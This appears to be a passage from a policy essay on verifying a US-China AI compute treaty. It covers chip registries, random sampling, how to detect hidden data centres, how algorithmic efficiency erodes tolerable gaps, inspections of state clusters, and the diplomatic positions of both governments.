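Testers would need to measure the false-alarm rate separately, at honest sites. If 59 data centres ran for a year without a false alarm, testers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 5% per site per year. Even a 5% rate might be too high, because a country with 500 declared sites would average 25 false alarms a year, or about one every two weeks, and each could set off a diplomatic quarrel. A limit on the total number of false alarms across the country would be better than a limit per site.

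The choice of people who test the controls by trying to cheat matters as much as their number, so some of them should be foreigners with their own instruments, as in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

### How many missing chips are too many?

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips that a hidden run needs:

N = C ÷ (p × u × t)

A training run needs C/(p × u × t) chips, where C is the size of the run in FLOP, p is each chip's peak speed, u is its utilisation and t is the running time. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 0.4 and a running time of 90 days, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, needs about 320.

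Those are tiny shares of the world's AI chips. The table uses an illustrative fleet of 20 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 22 million for the end of 2025. It also uses 55 million, roughly the total for the end of 2026 if the fleet kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

| | Fleet of 20 million | Fleet of 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 0.16% | 0.058% |
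| Share needed for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 0.0016% | 0.00058% |
| Chips missing if a registry tracks 98.5% | 300,000 | 825,000 |
| What the missing chips could compute in 90 days | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The 98.5% figure is a target for the share of existing chips that governments would find. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasters at AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters call this Plan A and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them into data centres that both can inspect. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide easily, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and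 TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports that the forecasters expect to find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

Astral Codex Ten applies the percentage to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another, and the difference is large. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's compute, which implies that China had roughly two million in total at the end of 2025. If 1.5% of those were missing, that would be 30,000 chips, slightly fewer than a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs to finish in 90 days. The smuggling estimate also shows that current practice is far from the target, although China could declare the smuggled chips if it joined a treaty.

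If 300,000 chips were unaccounted for, many of them would normally be scattered among university laboratories, small companies and scrapyards, and nobody could train a large model on them without first gathering and connecting them. But a government that planned to cheat would choose which chips went missing, and could keep them together in one secret cluster.

Plan A can work despite such a gap because it lets companies keep developing AI in monitored data centres, so a secret project has to outpace them to be worth much. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI able to improve itself explosively. Under MIRI's draft, one successful run above 10²⁴ FLOP would count as a failure, so a registry that is good enough for Plan A could be hopelessly inadequate for MIRI's treaty.

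Even under Plan A, a government might cheat for other reasons. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the plan as giving a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough, too low to make it worth trying. The reader objects that China might gain because the agreement slowed the United States, even if its secret project failed. That seems to be a weakness in the calculation, although China's declared projects would slow down too.

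How many missing chips a verifier can tolerate also depends on how soon it would find them. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the number of days they run).

| Time before inspectors find the hidden chips | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 960 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 320 |
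| One year | 7,900 | 79 |

A national programme should report both how many chips it has lost track of and how long it takes to find them, because a foreign government could learn little from either figure alone.

### What a random check can find

If 0.16% of the 20 million chips listed in a registry were missing from the racks, an inspector who picked about 1,900 entries at random and looked for the chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9984¹⁹⁰⁰). That many checks would be manageable, even across several countries. If only the 320 chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP were missing, the inspector would have to check about 187,000 entries for the same chance.

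Ordinary mistakes would make the result harder to interpret. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong because a clerk mistyped a serial number or a technician replaced a faulty chip, a sample of 1,900 will contain about two innocent errors. A missing chip would then be a reason to investigate, but not evidence of a secret training run. The registry's error rate therefore has to be very low. Even a rate of 0.2%, which many businesses would consider good, would mean 40,000 wrong entries, more than enough to conceal a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

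No sample of this kind, however large, would reveal 300,000 chips that an owner had left off the registry.

### Looking for sites that are not on the list

Evidence of unlisted chips has to come from outside the registry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, including national technical means.

Power use is one of the better clues for finding AI sites. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kW. A site with 32,000 of them would need about 45 MW, as much as 37,000 average American homes. It would need a substation or its own power plant and would give off a lot of heat. A site with 320 would need about 450 kW, which a large office building could supply without attracting attention. This fits Scher and colleagues' judgement that governments could probably find sites with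 10,000 H100s but might miss those with 1,000.

Such estimates are expert judgements, and other figures are equally rough. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. If that is right, a fleet of 20 million chips would still have about 200,000 in smaller or less obvious places.

Public information reveals much less. Epoch AI estimated that its database of large clusters covered 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. The researchers did not use spy satellites, and coverage may have improved since. But a small country without its own intelligence service might have little besides public information to rely on.

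Several weak sources can be effective together. Suppose satellites, electricity records and informants each have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site within a year. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. But they may not be independent, because a site inside a military base with its own generators could look ordinary from above, stay out of the grid's records and employ only people with security clearances.

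Detection may also come too late. If the chance of discovering a site within a year is 87.5%, and discovery is equally likely at any time, the chance within 90 days is only about 40%. Observers would have extra time while the owner built the site and delivered the chips, so a test should measure detection time from the start of construction.

A government could measure how complete its registry of clusters is without waiting for a treaty. It would give an outside team satellite images, trade figures and public electricity data, but not the registry, and ask the team to find as many clusters as possible. If the team found 50 and the registry listed 45 of them, the registry would probably cover about 90% of clusters. To show with 95% confidence that the registry covered at least 98.5%, the team would have to find 199 clusters, and all of them would have to be on the registry. This method would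 overestimate coverage if the clusters missing from the registry were also the hardest to find, as deliberately hidden ones would be.

In a harder version, the government would build a real cluster, deliberately leave it off the registry, and invite foreign participants to look for it. They might prefer not to find it, since doing so would reveal how good their satellites were. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop methods for monitoring AI compute without other countries' help, but for the same reason, these would mainly reassure the US government.

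### A gap that shrinks every year

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the number of hidden chips a treaty can tolerate falls quickly.

| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
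| Compute to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 | 150 |
| Compute to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 320 | 54 | 9 | 1 or 2 |

After three years of such progress, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft lets anyone own without declaring them could train a model as capable as one at today's ceiling in about eight days. If the number of chips in the world also kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the share that could safely go missing would shrink about 15-fold a year.

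A treaty would probably slow this progress. The sixfold estimate reflects conditions in which companies spend enormous sums on research and can test new ideas at large scale. MIRI's draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. One participant in the discussion under AI Futures Project's launch post guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, and a treaty stopped compute from growing, efficiency might improve only about 1.2-fold a year (6⁰·¹). Another participant feared that researchers would still find and publish an algorithm that worked on modest hardware.

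This disagreement matters more to a registry's useful life than most details of its design. A limit of 320 chips would take about ten years to fall to 54 at 1.2-fold a year, but only one year at sixfold. At the sixfold rate, no plausible system of counting chips would be enough for long, and governments would have to monitor researchers as well. Astral Codex Ten similarly predicts that agreements of this kind will become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI.

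A national programme could prepare by lowering its own registration threshold on a published schedule, since a registry's success with clusters of 1,000 chips may be weak evidence that it will work with clusters of 16. If a law started at 1,000 chips, then moved to 200 and later to 16, foreign governments could see how costs and errors changed as the regulator dealt with thousands of small owners.

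### The state's own computers

A demonstration would also have to include military and intelligence computing, which today's national AI rules mostly leave out.

A government could start by opening one classified cluster to foreign inspectors. Under managed access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could hide sensitive equipment while the inspectors counted chips. Zero-knowledge proofs might also let them check the software. The trial would succeed only if inspections there met the same detection and error rates as at commercial sites, and if the inspectors did not have to rely on a minister's assurance for anything important.

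Officials could then rehearse a breach. Inspectors would report suspicious readings from a state laboratory, and the regulator would decide whether to order the laboratory to stop its training run. The test would measure the time from the first alarm to the end of the run, including any delay caused by disagreement among ministers. It would be most convincing if the laboratory did not know it was a rehearsal and had something to lose by obeying.

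An international breach would be harder to rehearse. Plan A relies on an extreme sanction, in which each country could destroy the other's AI compute but would expect to lose its own in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. Experts may disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, whereas radar can show that a missile is on its way. An unstable leader might also use the sanction for reasons unrelated to AI. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals.

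The critique suggests an exercise that governments could run now. They could agree on a few imaginary cases, such as 500 missing chips, a failed check at a military site and a run 5% above the limit, and each write down what they would do. If their answers differed widely, they would have warning of a future crisis, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its real data centres.

### What have Washington and Beijing asked for?

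The joint paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, is the most useful guide to what both sides might accept. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They propose turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also warn that some methods are more mature than others, and that officials and companies will have to take part. Neither government has endorsed a standard that a national programme would have to meet.

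Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that proof should come before trust. Dong writes that tests based on American companies' closed models look inseparable from those companies' interests to Beijing, while a safety pledge that outsiders cannot check offers Washington little comfort. Dong wants verification to be continuous, independent, jointly designed and as adversarial as arms control.

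Those conditions rule out a purely national demonstration. If Americans wrote the standard, chose the tests and announced that American laboratories had passed, Dong's objection would apply in full. Foreign participants would need to help set the pass marks before anyone knew which companies would meet them.

Dong writes mainly about testing models before release and keeping tamper-evident records of what they do, and suggests cryptographic methods that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. This does not show that China would let American inspectors count chips in its data centres, and Dong does not speak for the Chinese government.

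Officials have moved more cautiously. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but warns that concerns about intent, access and verification could easily disrupt them. In September the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments' statements mention these plans, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident.

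In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help the two sides agree on what a test result means, but they would not let either side confirm that the other had tested its strongest model.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An outsider has almost no way to check such a promise, since a weapon looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. Leaders will evidently make some commitments without verification, at least when they are easy to keep.

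Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft would probably count as global governance. Plan A might be less objectionable because, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. This would give national programmes a larger role and make it more important that foreigners could test them.

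Chinese leaders have used warmer language about international cooperation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a call for international mechanisms to warn of risks and respond to them. MIRI wants a treaty and has chosen hopeful examples. The call for warning and response does not specify how many inspectors China would admit or where they could go.

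### Is proof really what is missing?

Some critics think that passing all six tests would change little. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the two countries could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and how they share the gains. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject those concessions. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

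*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel the need for an agreement. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other industries, including batteries, electricity and robots. One Plan A author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The side that is falling behind usually has more reason to want one, but by the time the second country becomes interested, the first may have changed its mind.

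Rodriguez and Cox report that even the people who wrote Plan A give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. The history of test bans also supports the critics, because the American Joint Chiefs became more opposed to a full ban in the 1960s as seismologists got better at detecting tests.

Verification affects which deals are worth making. Suppose a limit on dangerous training is worth $20 billion to each of two countries, but checking it costs each of them $30 billion in equipment, delays and exposed secrets, so neither will sign. If better methods cut that cost to $5 billion, both would gain from signing, even though neither values the limit more than before. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that reducing the costs of verification improves the prospects for agreements.

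Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that the plan would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The companies involved could afford that. The risk of exposing secrets is probably a bigger drawback than the expense, so a test in which foreign inspectors learned no valuable secrets might do more for a treaty than another improvement in detection.

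Easier verification cannot rescue a deal that one side would refuse even if checking were easy. A president who thinks that the United States must build superintelligence first would not be persuaded by a better chip registry. But officials within a government disagree, and their views can change after an accident or an election. Good test results would help officials who already favoured an agreement to answer colleagues who said that the other side would cheat.

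*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the will. A country could follow that advice while failing several of the tests, provided it published which tests it failed. If a crisis persuaded leaders to seek an agreement next year, they would have to negotiate with the evidence that already existed, because they would have no time to stage 46 violations or run 59 honest data centres for a year.
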